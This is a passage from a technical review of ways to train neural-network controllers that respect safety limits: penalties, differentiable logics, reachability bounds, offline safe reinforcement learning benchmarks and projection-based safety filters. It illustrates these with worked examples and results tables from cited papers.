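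Both effects appear in Cao and Borrelli's simulation of a double integrator, an object that the controller pushes back and forth along a line. Position and speed must stay within ±15, and each push within ±1. The target is at position 14. The network outputs a plan of 20 pushes, and the controller applies only the first before planning again. Cao and Borrelli trained the network to match plans that ignored these limits and broke them at about 70% of the 2,000 training states. The penalty started at 14, which left a margin of 1.

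| Penalty weight | Episodes that left the true limits | Distance from the best compliant plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 4.24 |
| 10 | 49% | 0.39 |
| 30 | 24% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 300 | 2% | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.19 |

Each row is an average over three training runs, and no penalty weight gave safe plans in all three. At a weight of 10, the plans were much closer to the best compliant ones than with no penalty, but nearly half the episodes still went outside the limits. Violations kept falling up to the largest weight, but at weights above 100 the plans began to move further from the best compliant ones again, as training converged more slowly. Interleaved training gave violation rates of 0% to 1% in fewer training steps.

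The race-track results showed that more weight does not always reduce violations. One difference is that few race-track states needed correcting, whereas most of the double integrator's training plans did. Cao and Borrelli tried a version of the double integrator in which the network outputs a single push and only 1.5% of the states need a correction. In that version, over 93% of the change from each block of safety steps fell on states that needed no correction, and even interleaving stopped improving.

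### An early claim of compliance

Researchers have sometimes overstated the effect of penalties by describing them as if they enforced a rule. In *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018) greatly reduced violations in their experiment but did not eliminate them, yet they claimed that their method makes a network satisfy its constraints even when some of the training data violate them.

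In that experiment, a car on a two-lane road has to steer around an obstacle. The road has five positions in each lane, and at each one the car can go straight, left or right. In the recorded data, the driver takes the best action 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. The rule forbids turning off the road, either left from the left lane or right from the right lane. Without a constraint, the trained network gave the forbidden turn at the starting position a probability of about 0.1, matching its frequency in the data. With a penalty weight of 1, the probability fell to 0.0093.

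A car that chose its actions at random with these probabilities would still leave the road about once in every 107 visits to that position. Ghosh and colleagues note that a larger weight would reduce the probability further, but with their training loss no finite weight can bring it to zero. The loss is cross-entropy, which grows without limit as the network's probability for a recorded action approaches zero, so the imitation term keeps the forbidden turn's probability above zero as long as the turn appears in the data. A car that always took the most likely action would avoid the turn, but in this example it would do so even without the penalty, because the best action is eight times as common in the data as the turn.

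Ghosh and colleagues also trained a network to steer in a car-racing simulator, with the rule that a car near the edge of the track must steer back towards the middle. Up to a point, a larger weight improved both the steering predictions and compliance with the rule. Beyond that point training got worse, especially in the part of the network that had to learn the rule.

### Turning a logical rule into a loss

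A speed limit is easy to turn into a penalty, but many rules combine several conditions. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) consider rules of the form "if the input lies in this region, the output must satisfy this condition" in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*. One example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its network scores five pieces of advice, and the highest score marks the worst advice. When another aircraft is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score, so it must score below at least one of "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right".

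A differentiable logic translates such a rule into a number that training can reduce. DL2, one of the best known, turns the condition t ≤ t′ into the loss max{0, t − t′}, which is zero when the condition holds and otherwise equals the amount by which t exceeds t′. DL2 adds the losses of two conditions joined by "and", because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if both are zero. For "or" it multiplies them, because a product is zero if either factor is. If the network misses one condition by 0.2 and another by 0.3, "and" gives a loss of 0.5 and "or" gives 0.06.

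Fuzzy logics use degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In the simplest kind, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees and "or" the larger. The drawback is that only one condition affects training at a time. If one option in an "or" is slightly closer to being true, training pushes only that option closer to true, even if the other would be easier to satisfy.

The way a constraint is translated into a loss also determines whether a finite weight can be enough to enforce it. DL2's loss for a single limit is an absolute-value penalty, whose slope stays constant up to the limit. Ghosh and colleagues instead define the truth value of "the output is at most c" as 1 minus the square of the relative excess. Its slope falls to zero at the limit, like that of the squared penalty near the shelf.

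Flinkow and colleagues combine such losses with a search for bad inputs. At each training step, an algorithm searches the region named in the rule for the input with the largest loss, and training reduces the loss at that input. Training therefore covers inputs that are not in the data, provided the search finds them.

They tested this on a controller for a small gliding drone that has to follow a sloping line. The network receives six measurements, including speed and pitch, and shifts the drone's centre of mass. For each of four rules, they compared ordinary training with training on a logical loss by measuring how often the rule held on inputs chosen by an adversarial search.

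| Rule | Ordinary training | DL2 loss | Fuzzy-logic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when far above the line | 34% | 98% | 98% |
| Make only moderate corrections when close to the line at a suitable pitch | 0% | 95% | 83–86% |
| Pitch up when close above the line and diving fast | 0% | 95% | 92% |
| Give similar commands for similar inputs | 0% | 72% | 94% |

Every network trained on a logical loss satisfied its rule on 100% of randomly chosen inputs, but the search still found violations of every rule. The logical losses also made the networks fit their data less well, raising the typical error from about 3% of the command's range to between 6% and 18%.

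Flinkow and colleagues write that methods based on a loss give almost no formal guarantees. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, explain part of the reason. DL2's loss is zero if and only if the rule holds, but in practice training never reaches exactly zero, and this property gives no meaning to a small positive loss. They also cite an experiment in which a low loss did not reliably lead to good results from a formal verifier for any of the most popular differentiable logics.

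Capucci and colleagues propose a logic in which the loss does have a precise meaning. It replaces the maximum and minimum of fuzzy logic with smooth versions, so that every condition keeps some influence on training. They prove that, for rules without "for all" or "there exists", the loss corresponds to a definite degree of satisfaction. An engineer can use the loss to judge how far training has come, but a high degree of satisfaction still allows violations, so a hard limit needs a separate proof after training.

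### Penalties over whole regions

*Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines a penalty that covers every starting state in a given set at once, whereas a search for bad inputs tests one input at a time. The loss is Q + λC, where Q is the error on the training data and C is the largest total violation on any run from that set. C is zero exactly when all of these runs are safe, so a controller with C = 0 would comply in the closed loop for the number of steps considered.

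Computing C exactly is usually too hard, so Yang and Chaudhuri work with intervals. If one input lies between 1 and 2 and another between 0 and 1, then twice the first minus the second lies between 1 and 4. Repeating such calculations through the network and the equations of motion gives a box that contains every state the system can reach from the starting box. These boxes can be too large, because intervals don't record how quantities depend on each other. If two neurons both copy an input between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1.

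The penalty for a box that lies partly outside the safe region is the fraction outside. Like the absolute-value penalty, this fraction generally has a nonzero slope until the whole box is inside, so in principle a finite weight can be enough.

Many control programs also contain branches, such as "if the temperature is below 20, turn on the heater". Branches are a problem for training when the network's output only decides which branch the program takes. In one of Yang and Chaudhuri's examples, the network's output lies between −2 and 2. Outputs of 1 or less lead to an unsafe branch and higher outputs to a safe one. A tiny change to the network's parameters doesn't change the result of either branch, so an ordinary penalty doesn't indicate how to adjust the parameters to make the program safer.

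Differentiable Symbolic Execution (DSE) treats the choice of branch as random. The unsafe branch covers three quarters of the output's range, so DSE gives it a probability of 0.75. This probability changes smoothly with the network's parameters, and training can reduce it. DSE's penalty is the average violation over all paths through the program, weighted by probability. If this average is exactly zero, every path is safe.

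In practice there are too many paths to calculate the average exactly. A thermostat program with two branches in each of 20 steps has about a million paths. DSE therefore samples 50 paths for each starting box, so it may miss a rare unsafe one. If an unsafe path has a probability of 0.1%, a sample of 50 misses it about 95% of the time. In one small test program, the sampled penalty fell to zero, but a separate sound check could prove only 70% to 78% of the paths safe, depending on the size of the network.

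### Rules that supply missing information

Yang and Chaudhuri's Racetrack task shows that a penalty can help where more data cannot. Two vehicles start from the same place and must avoid the walls and each other for 20 steps. The path planner that generated the training data accounted only for the walls, so the data contain no information about keeping clear of the other vehicle.

Vehicles trained on the data alone learned to avoid the walls but not each other, and more data did not help. The scores for DSE and for an extended version of DiffAI, an earlier method that also uses intervals, are the share of paths that the sound check could prove safe. The DiffAI version scored zero with every amount of data between 200 and 10,000 examples, while DSE scored 0.66 with 200 examples and between 0.99 and 1.0 with 1,000 or more. DSE fitted the test data about as well as the DiffAI version, so avoiding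 collisions reduced accuracy only slightly on this task. The information about collisions came from the rule and a model of how both vehicles move.

They also trained on data that were about half unsafe, for a thermostat and an aircraft that must avoid another aircraft. The table shows the share of paths that the check could prove safe.

| Task and training data | Data alone | With DSE's penalty |
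|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, 45% unsafe, 200 examples | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Thermostat, 45% unsafe, 10,000 examples | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Aircraft, 49% unsafe, 150 examples | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Aircraft, 49% unsafe, 7,500 examples | 0.00 | 1.00 |

For the aircraft, adding more of the same unsafe data made the controller trained on data alone worse, but the penalty largely cancelled the effect of the unsafe examples. This is strong evidence that a good penalty can outweigh bad data, at least in small simulations whose dynamics are fully known. A score of 0.99 still means that 1% of the paths were not proven safe, though some of them may be safe.

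DSE can also get stuck. When Yang and Chaudhuri doubled the thermostat's running time to 40 steps and used only 200 examples, DSE's average score fell to 0.36. In the failed runs, a whole box followed a single unsafe path with a probability of 1. Small changes to the network did not alter it, so training again had no direction in which to improve.

### Reachable sets in the training loop

Other methods apply the same idea directly to the equations of motion, penalising the closed loop's reachable set. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) start from safe demonstrations of a robot moving among obstacles. They divide the robot's possible states into cells, compute an outer bound on the states reachable from each cell, and penalise any overlap with unsafe states. Where a cell may lead to a collision, they divide it further to get a tighter bound. The size of any overlap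 that remains after training gives a worst-case bound on the violation over all the robot's possible positions and orientations. An engineer can use this bound to decide whether to add a margin or train again.

In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) train control policies without demonstrations. At every training step, they compute bounds on the reachable sets with CROWN, a method that encloses a network's output between linear functions of its input and is usually tighter than plain intervals. The loss penalises overlap with obstacles, distance from the goal, and the size of the bounds.

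One network was trained to steer a simple wheeled vehicle past two obstacles to a goal in 24 steps, and another to fly a simulated quadrotor past two obstacles in 20 steps. In both cases the bounds stayed clear of the obstacles, which proves that every run from the starting set avoids them in the model. A simpler linear controller for the wheeled vehicle avoided the obstacles in all the sampled runs, but its bounds overlapped one of them, so they did not prove that every run would be safe. On a standard test system, training took 44.5 seconds, compared with 187.6 seconds for an older method that estimates the effect of each change numerically.

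These results cover only a fixed number of steps, but a further loss term, which penalises changes in the bounds between consecutive steps near the end of the run, can sometimes extend them. In one test, all the states reachable at step 23 lay inside the bounds for step 22, so those bounds are forward invariant and the guarantee has no time limit. However, Chaudhury and colleagues warn that their terms are soft penalties and that training may produce a controller that does not meet the specification.

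*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) makes these calculations fast enough to repeat many times during training and operation. On a neural model of a system's motion, its tool, DiffReach, ran about 100 times faster than a CROWN-based calculation and gave bounds of similar size. For six linked quadrotors, whose joint state has 72 variables, DiffReach calculated bounds over 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. The position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs.

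Shen and Chou's training loss adds a penalty on the width of the reachable sets to the usual imitation or prediction error. The resulting networks performed almost as well as ordinary ones and had much tighter bounds. But the penalty measures how far possible runs spread out, not whether they are safe, and a narrow set of runs can still hit a wall. Shen and Chou leave obstacle avoidance to a planner, which uses the bounds to penalise unsafe plans while the robot operates.

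Long runs remain difficult to bound. When Shen and Chou extended their tests of a neural quadrotor controller to up to five times the original length, the bounds became infinite in 42% of runs. Dividing the starting set into smaller pieces reduced this to 24%. If the system's dynamics are learned, the bounds apply only to the learned model, so Shen and Chou suggest widening them to allow for the model's errors.

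## Limits on average violation in reinforcement learning from fixed data

An expected-cost constraint lets an engineer set a limit on the average violation per episode, and training adjusts the penalty weight to meet that limit. With a fixed penalty, the engineer chooses the weight and finds out afterwards how much violation remains. Researchers often use expected-cost constraints in offline reinforcement learning, where the controller learns only from a fixed log. In benchmark tests, however, most of these methods exceed their limits on many tasks, and cloning only the safe part of the log often does better.

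### Putting a price on violations

The formal name for this kind of problem is a constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a reward r and a cost c, which is zero if the step obeys the rule. Training looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ B,

where, as before, E is the average over episodes and B is the limit.

The Lagrange multiplier method turns the limit into a price λ on each unit of cost and repeats three steps:

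1. Train the policy to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Measure the policy's average cost C.
3. Add η(C − B) to λ, where η is a small step size, but never let λ fall below zero.

The price therefore rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a crowded hall or a long route around it. The short route earns a reward of 10 but brings the robot too close to people for 40 seconds. The long route earns 7 with no violations. The limit is an average of 4 seconds of violation per delivery. With a penalty of λ per second of violation, the short route is worth 10 − 40λ, so it is the better choice while λ is below 0.075.

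If λ starts at 0 and η is 0.001, the robot takes the short route and λ rises by 0.036 per round. After three rounds λ is 0.108, and the robot switches to the long route. Its cost is then 4 seconds below the limit, so λ falls by 0.004 per round and reaches 0.072 after nine rounds. The robot then takes the short route for one round, and the cycle repeats.

Over a full cycle, the average cost equals the limit of 4 seconds, and the average reward is 7.3, the highest possible under this limit. A robot that picked a policy at random from the cycle before each delivery would meet this limit on average. But in one delivery out of ten, it would spend 40 seconds too close to people, ten times the limit. Lowering the limit to 0.4 seconds would reduce these deliveries to one in a hundred, but each would be just as dangerous.

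If an engineer keeps only the last policy from training, the robot always takes the same route, and its average cost is either 0 or 40 seconds, depending on when training stopped. Practical versions of the method reduce this variation, but the guarantee still applies to the mixture of policies, not to the last one.

### What changes when the data are fixed

An engineer who can run each new policy can easily measure its average cost by counting violations. In the offline setting, the algorithm has to estimate this cost from a log that other controllers produced. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe such estimates as highly unstable and warn that the errors can build up, because each estimate affects the next λ, which affects the next policy.

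The estimates are least reliable for commands that are missing from the log. If no robot in the log took a corner at full speed, the estimated cost of doing so is a guess. Training makes bad guesses more harmful because it favours commands that appear to have a high reward and a low cost, including those whose cost it has underestimated.

Estimated costs must also be accurate in absolute terms. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out that small errors in estimated reward rarely matter much in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. But when there is a cost limit, underestimating costs makes the controller take too much risk, and overestimating them makes it too cautious.

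For example, if the delivery robot's estimated rewards are all a tenth of the true ones, the short route still ranks above the long one, at 1.0 to 0.7. But if its estimated costs are all a tenth of the true ones, the short route appears to cost 4 seconds, which is exactly the limit, so λ stays at zero and the robot always takes the short route. If the cost estimates are instead 5 seconds too high, even the long route appears to break the limit, and λ rises without end.

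Offline algorithms usually keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour to guard against bad estimates, but this also keeps it close to the recorded violations. Suppose the robots in the log took the short route in half of their deliveries, and the algorithm may change that share by at most 30 percentage points. The new robot will then take the short route in at least 20% of its deliveries, so its average cost will be at least 8 seconds, twice the limit, however high λ rises.

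### Evidence from 38 datasets

Liu and colleagues built the DSRL benchmark to compare offline methods. Its 38 datasets contain more than 75,000 simulated trajectories. In some tasks a robot must reach a goal, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. In others it must run under a speed limit, circle inside a boundary or drive in traffic. To get varied data, Liu and colleagues trained many controllers under different cost limits, recorded them all, and removed trajectories with nearly the same reward and cost.

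They trained each method on each dataset with three cost limits and three random seeds, and ran every controller for 20 episodes. The table shows the number of tasks on which a method's average cost exceeded the limit. The rewards are averages, scaled so that 0 is the lowest reward on record for a task and 1 is the highest.

| Method | Tasks over the limit (of 38) | Reward, Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Reward, Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | Reward, MetaDrive driving (9 tasks) |
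|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all trajectories | 31 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Cloning only safe trajectories | 7 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| CDT | 17 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| CPQ | 18 | 0.27 | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| BEAR-Lag | 24 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| BCQ-Lag | 30 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| COptiDICE | 30 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

BEAR-Lag and BCQ-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to existing offline algorithms. CPQ treats commands unlike those in the data as unsafe. COptiDICE reweights each recorded state and command, subject to the cost limit. CDT is closer to imitation. It learns which commands went with which rewards and costs, and the engineer then specifies a high reward and a low cost.

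Cloning only the safe trajectories broke the limit least often, but its rewards were modest, especially in the driving tasks. BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE, which have an explicit cost limit, exceeded it on 30 tasks each, almost as many as the policy cloned from all the data. CPQ shows that cost estimates can fail badly in both directions. On one button-pressing task its cost was 12.5 times the limit, while in the driving tasks it had almost no cost and a reward slightly below zero.

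These results may even be optimistic, because Liu and colleagues tuned the methods by running them in the simulators, which an engineer with only a log can't do.

They also changed the datasets to see what makes them difficult. When they removed the highest-reward trajectories from the low-cost half of the data, the remaining safe trajectories had lower rewards, and costs usually rose in the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. A dataset therefore needs safe examples that also perform well. More data lowered the cost of most methods. False labels did harm here too. When up to 10% of the trajectories were dangerous ones relabelled as low-cost and high-reward, CPQ's cost rose and its reward fell sharply in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

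### Changing the share of safe data

OmniSafe's *Offline Algorithms*, a documentation page for a software library, reports a smaller test that varies the amount of safe data directly. Datasets with a higher value of the parameter β contain more safe trajectories. In each task, a simple point-like robot or a small car must circle inside a boundary, with a cost limit of 25. Of the four methods tested, VAE-BC is a form of behaviour cloning, and the other three take costs into account.

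| Robot and β | VAE-BC | C-CRR | BCQ-Lag | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 0.25 | 109.9 | 127.3 | 113.4 | 67.1 |
| Point, 0.50 | 62.3 | 97.2 | 95.1 | 53.9 |
| Point, 0.75 | 41.3 | 49.9 | 85.4 | 70.4 |
| Car, 0.25 | 150.5 | 122.6 | 125.4 | 90.9 |
| Car, 0.50 | 126.0 | 89.5 | 108.1 | 70.5 |
| Car, 0.75 | 85.5 | 48.4 | 77.5 | 49.4 |

All 24 average costs exceed the limit. The lowest is 65% above it and comes from the cloning method, which imposes no cost limit. Safer data generally lowered costs substantially. Raising β from 0.25 to 0.75 reduced C-CRR's average cost by about 60% on both robots. The exception is COptiDICE on the point robot, whose cost fell at first and then rose above its starting level.

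### Better results since 2025

Chemingui and colleagues' method, O3SRL, avoids the separate estimate of the policy's cost. It chooses λ from a few fixed values, usually five between 0 and 5. From each recorded reward, it subtracts λ times the amount by which the step's cost exceeds its share of the limit. An ordinary offline algorithm trains on the relabelled log for ten steps, and then a bandit algorithm, which gradually learns which of several options works best, chooses λ again.

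They prove that an idealised version comes close to the best mixture of policies, provided the offline algorithm does well. The version in their experiments keeps only the last policy, so the proof doesn't cover it.

The other successful approach drops the average limit during training and aims for no violations at all. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called FOCAL. Like FISOR, a 2024 method, FOCAL estimates a hazard value for each state. A step without a violation counts as −1, and in FOCAL a violation counts as 25. A state's hazard value is the highest number still to come if the controller acts as safely as possible. For example, the car 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s already has a hazard value of 25. The states with a negative hazard value make up the largest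 control invariant set.

FOCAL trains the policy to increase reward in states it classifies as safe and to reduce the hazard in all others. Each state has only one goal, so there is no penalty weight λ to set. During operation, the network generates several commands, and FOCAL discards those with a positive estimated hazard and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If all of them are discarded, it takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard.

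Both groups tested their methods on DSRL tasks with tight limits. Chemingui and colleagues used a limit of 5. Keswani and colleagues used 10 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the rest.

| Method | Over the limit in Chemingui and colleagues' tests (8 tasks) | Over the limit in Keswani and colleagues' tests (26 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning all trajectories | not tested | 26 |
| Cloning only safe trajectories | 7 | not tested |
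| BEAR-Lag | 7 | not tested |
| BCQ-Lag | not tested | 25 |
| COptiDICE | 7 | 24 |
| CDT | 6 | 16 |
| CPQ | 3 | 14 |
| CCAC | 4 | not tested |
| LSPC | not tested | 11 |
| CAPS | 2 | not tested |
| FISOR | 2 | 0 |
| O3SRL | 0 | not tested |
| FOCAL | not tested | 0 |

Cloning only safe trajectories does much worse with a limit of 5 than in the original benchmark, where Liu and colleagues averaged over three limits. It exceeded the limit on seven of the eight tasks that Chemingui and colleagues used, compared with only two of the same tasks in the original benchmark. A tighter limit leaves fewer trajectories to learn from and less room for copying errors.

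The two sets of results differ for FISOR, so a method's results can evidently depend on who trains it. On a task in which a drone has to fly fast between two boundaries, Chemingui and colleagues measured a cost of 2.52 times the limit, while Keswani and colleagues measured 0.55 times the limit. Both used a limit of 5.

A method can also get a perfect score even if one of its controllers exceeds the limit. O3SRL's average cost on the same drone task was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18 across three training runs. Costs can't be negative, so a spread that wide means at least one of the three controllers exceeded the limit. The same is true of FOCAL on one of the car tasks, where its average was 0.65 and its standard deviation was 1.10.

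Keswani and colleagues note that the benchmark measures average cost and doesn't show that a controller obeys the rule in every state. They also write that discarding hazardous commands reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them, because the hazard values are estimates.

### When the data contain too few violations

Methods that learn to recognize violations need examples of them. These are rare in many real systems because an operator stops the robot before it hits anything. The log then ends in states that break no rule but from which the robot could not have avoided a collision on its own.

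Without recorded violations, hazard values contain no information. To estimate the hazard value of a state, these methods use the update

(1 − γ) h + γ max(h, V′),

where h is the number for the present step, V′ is the hazard value of the next state and γ is slightly below 1. If no recorded step has a violation, h is always −1. A value of −1 in every state then satisfies the update exactly, since (1 − γ)(−1) + γ(−1) = −1. The car that can no longer stop looks as safe as a parked one, and training pursues reward everywhere.

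Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, tested this on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks by removing the unsafe data from the logs. FISOR exceeded the limit on all 17, with an average cost of 10.7 times the limit. Plain cloning also exceeded the limit on all 17, but its average cost was lower, at 4.4 times the limit. On one button-pressing task, FISOR's cost was 28 times the limit, compared with 0.26 times in Keswani and colleagues' tests with the full data.

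Cloning whole safe trajectories worked far better in the DSRL benchmark. This is probably partly because removing the unsafe moments from a dangerous trajectory leaves in the commands that led to them, while a trajectory that is safe throughout also demonstrates how to stay safe.

Xue and colleagues' remedy, PROCO, creates the missing violations in simulation. A large language model turns a plain-language description of the safety rule into a program that marks states as unsafe. Xue and colleagues instruct the model to make the program stricter than the rule, so that it also marks states close to a violation. They then check that the program marks all of 100 unsafe samples per task and only a limited share of the safe data. If the program fails either check, the language model tries again.

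PROCO also learns a model of the system's motion from the log. It uses this model to simulate short runs from recorded states, with some random variation in the commands, and keeps the runs that end in a violation. An existing offline method then learns its hazard values from these runs. Xue and colleagues combined PROCO with three such methods.

| Method | Tasks over the limit without PROCO (of 17) | Tasks over the limit with PROCO (of 17) | Average reward without PROCO | Average reward with PROCO |
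|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 15 | 9 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 16 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 17 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The method greatly improves safety but also greatly reduces reward. Safety fell considerably when Xue and colleagues removed the simulated runs from the method, and it was also poor when they did not require the language model to be stricter than the rule. Longer simulations made the controllers less safe on navigation tasks, where the model of the robot's motion was less accurate.

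When Xue and colleagues put violations back into the data, PROCO's cost rose moderately. They suggest this happens because staying close to the data then pulls the policy towards unsafe commands. FISOR needed the violations, and PROCO was much safer than FISOR as long as they were scarce. With all the unsafe data restored, choosing between the two meant trading safety against reward. Removing violations can therefore help a method that imitates the data and harm one that has to learn what is unsafe.

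PROCO needs a description of the rule. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) infer an unknown rule from safe expert demonstrations alone. If the expert earns the highest reward the rule allows, any nearby behaviour with a higher reward must break the rule. Their method, CF-KKT, learns a model of the system from the demonstrations, makes small changes to the expert's commands and simulates the results. It treats the variations that earn a higher reward than the expert as examples of violations.

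On five simulated robots, CF-KKT had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE, an earlier method that also had access to data from possibly unsafe controllers. In the best case, the average number of steps with a violation fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000-step episode. In another case, it fell from 110.6 to 17.6, which is still high because the robot should have no violations.

The reasoning depends on knowing the reward and on having an expert who makes full use of what the rule permits. If a driver keeps twice the required distance from the car ahead, CF-KKT may include the extra distance in the rule it infers.

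### Bad trajectories as warnings

Sometimes an engineer can identify trajectories that went wrong, such as accidents or red-light violations, but can't assign a cost to every step. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) combine a small set of such trajectories with a large set of high-reward demonstrations of unknown safety. They train a network to estimate the cost of each step so that the total is usually higher for a bad trajectory than for one from the large set. The large set can include some dangerous trajectories, provided that it is safer on average than the small set.

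The controller then learns by behaviour cloning, with an added penalty for estimated future cost. The penalty weight rises when the controller's commands have a higher estimated cost than the recorded ones, and falls when the estimate is lower. In a task where a robot must circle inside a boundary, the controller gradually became less safe as the number of bad trajectories was reduced from 50 to 5, because the remaining ones covered fewer ways to go wrong.

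The same team's other method, *SafeMIL*, compares groups of trajectories instead of pairs. A single unlabelled trajectory may well be dangerous, but a group is unlikely to contain only dangerous ones. If half of the unlabelled trajectories are safe, a group of eight contains at least one safe trajectory 99.6% of the time. SafeMIL then clones all the unlabelled trajectories but gives less weight to those with a high estimated cost. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran tested the method with 50 bad and 200 unlabelled trajectories.

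SafeMIL had lower costs than the other imitation methods on three tasks with speed limits, though one of the other methods was safer on the circling task. Burnwal and colleagues also report the average cost of the worst 20% of runs, which reveals bad runs that an overall average hides. For the delivery robot that takes the short route once in ten deliveries, this figure would be 20 seconds, compared with an overall average of 4 seconds.

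In both papers, a method succeeds if it matches a controller that learned from the true rewards and costs, not if it meets a fixed limit. That standard may be too low. Liu and colleagues tested both reference methods on the six tasks that Burnwal and colleagues used. CDT, the reference for OSIL, exceeded the limit on three tasks, and COptiDICE, the reference for SafeMIL, exceeded it on five.

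## Forcing every command into a permitted set

Penalties and cost limits act on a controller during training, and the finished network can still output a command that breaks the rule. A more direct approach checks each command before it reaches the brakes or motors and replaces any that is not permitted in the current state with the nearest permitted one. This can keep the closed loop safe even if the network learned from reckless drivers, but only if the engineer has correctly worked out which commands to permit.

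### The nearest permitted command

Let π(x) be the network's command in state x, and let K(x) be the set of permitted commands in that state. The controller then applies

P(x) = argmin ‖u − π(x)‖² over all u in K(x),

which is the permitted command closest to the network's own. Mathematicians call this a projection onto K(x). If π(x) is already in K(x), nothing changes.

Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s, 10.5 metres from the wall, and a network cloned from careless drivers brakes at only 1 m/s². The controller sends a new command every 0.1 seconds. If the car brakes at b for one step, its speed falls to 10 − 0.1b and the gap shrinks to 9.5 + 0.005b. To stay in the control invariant set d ≥ v²/10, the car needs

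9.5 + 0.005b ≥ (10 − 0.1b)²/10,

which holds for b of about 2.47 or more. The permitted commands therefore run from 2.47 to the car's maximum of 5 m/s², and the projection replaces 1 with 2.47. It would leave a command of 3 unchanged. After this step the car has no margin left, so the only permitted command is full braking until it stops.

An engineer can compute the nearest permitted command in a projection layer, so that the training loss depends on the corrected command, or in a separate safety filter. Some filters, often called shields, switch to a backup controller's command instead.

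Many filters define K(x) with a barrier function h, permitting only commands that keep h from falling faster than ωh, where the engineer chooses ω. For the car, h can be the margin d − v²/10, which changes at rate v(b/5 − 1). With ω = 10, the rule requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² in the example, almost the same as before. With ω = 0.1, it requires at least 4.975 m/s², which is nearly full braking even though the car has half a metre to spare. Both values keep the car safe, but they make it drive very differently.

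### What the guarantee depends on

The safety argument does not depend on the training data, because the projection gives a permitted command whatever the network outputs. If every permitted command keeps the next state in a control invariant set, a car that starts in the set stays there. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) prove such a theorem for any network, trained or not.

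The argument depends on a correct model of the system, accurate measurements, and a permitted set that is never empty and keeps the system safe at later steps as well as the next one.

Suppose the filter's model assumes braking of 5 m/s², but worn brakes give only 4. From 10 m/s the car then needs 100/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop, while the filter treats any gap of at least 10 metres as safe. Between 10 and 12.5 metres, it approves states from which the car can no longer stop in time. If the network does not brake at all, the filter first intervenes at 10 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s with its brakes fully on. The engineer could plan for weak brakes by using d ≥ v²/8, but a car with good brakes would then slow down earlier than necessary. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action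 Shields* that a wrong model can also make a filter correct a command in the wrong direction.

The worn brakes also lead to an empty permitted set. After the first tenth of a second of braking, the gap is already too small by the filter's calculation, and no command up to 5 m/s² can restore it. The projection formula then has no solution, so the engineer must have specified a fallback in advance, such as braking fully anyway. Conflicting rules can also empty the set. If a lorry close behind limited the car's braking to 2 m/s², no command in the first example would satisfy both rules.

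A filter that checked only the next step would be nearly useless here. If it required only that the gap be positive after 0.1 seconds, it would accept braking of 1 m/s² until the wall was less than a metre away. By then the car would still be travelling at about 9 m/s and would need about 8 metres to stop.

Measurement errors have similar effects. If the distance sensor reads half a metre too long, the true gap in the first example is 10 metres, and only full braking is safe. The filter still permits braking at only 2.47 m/s² for one step, and the car hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s.

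### Backup controllers

The control invariant set is easy to find for the car but hard to compute for systems with many state variables. A backup controller, like the one in the racing study's filter, can make this computation unnecessary. A state counts as safe if, in a simulation starting from it, the backup controller can reach a small region known to be safe without breaking a rule.

*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) builds its backup from simple linear controllers, which are much easier to verify than a neural network. For each system, the method generates ten of these and searches for a schedule that switches between them every 100 steps and is provably safe for 500 or 1,000 steps. At each step, the shield calculates where the network's command could take the system. It allows the command if the verified schedule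 could still take over safely afterwards, and otherwise applies the linear controller's command.

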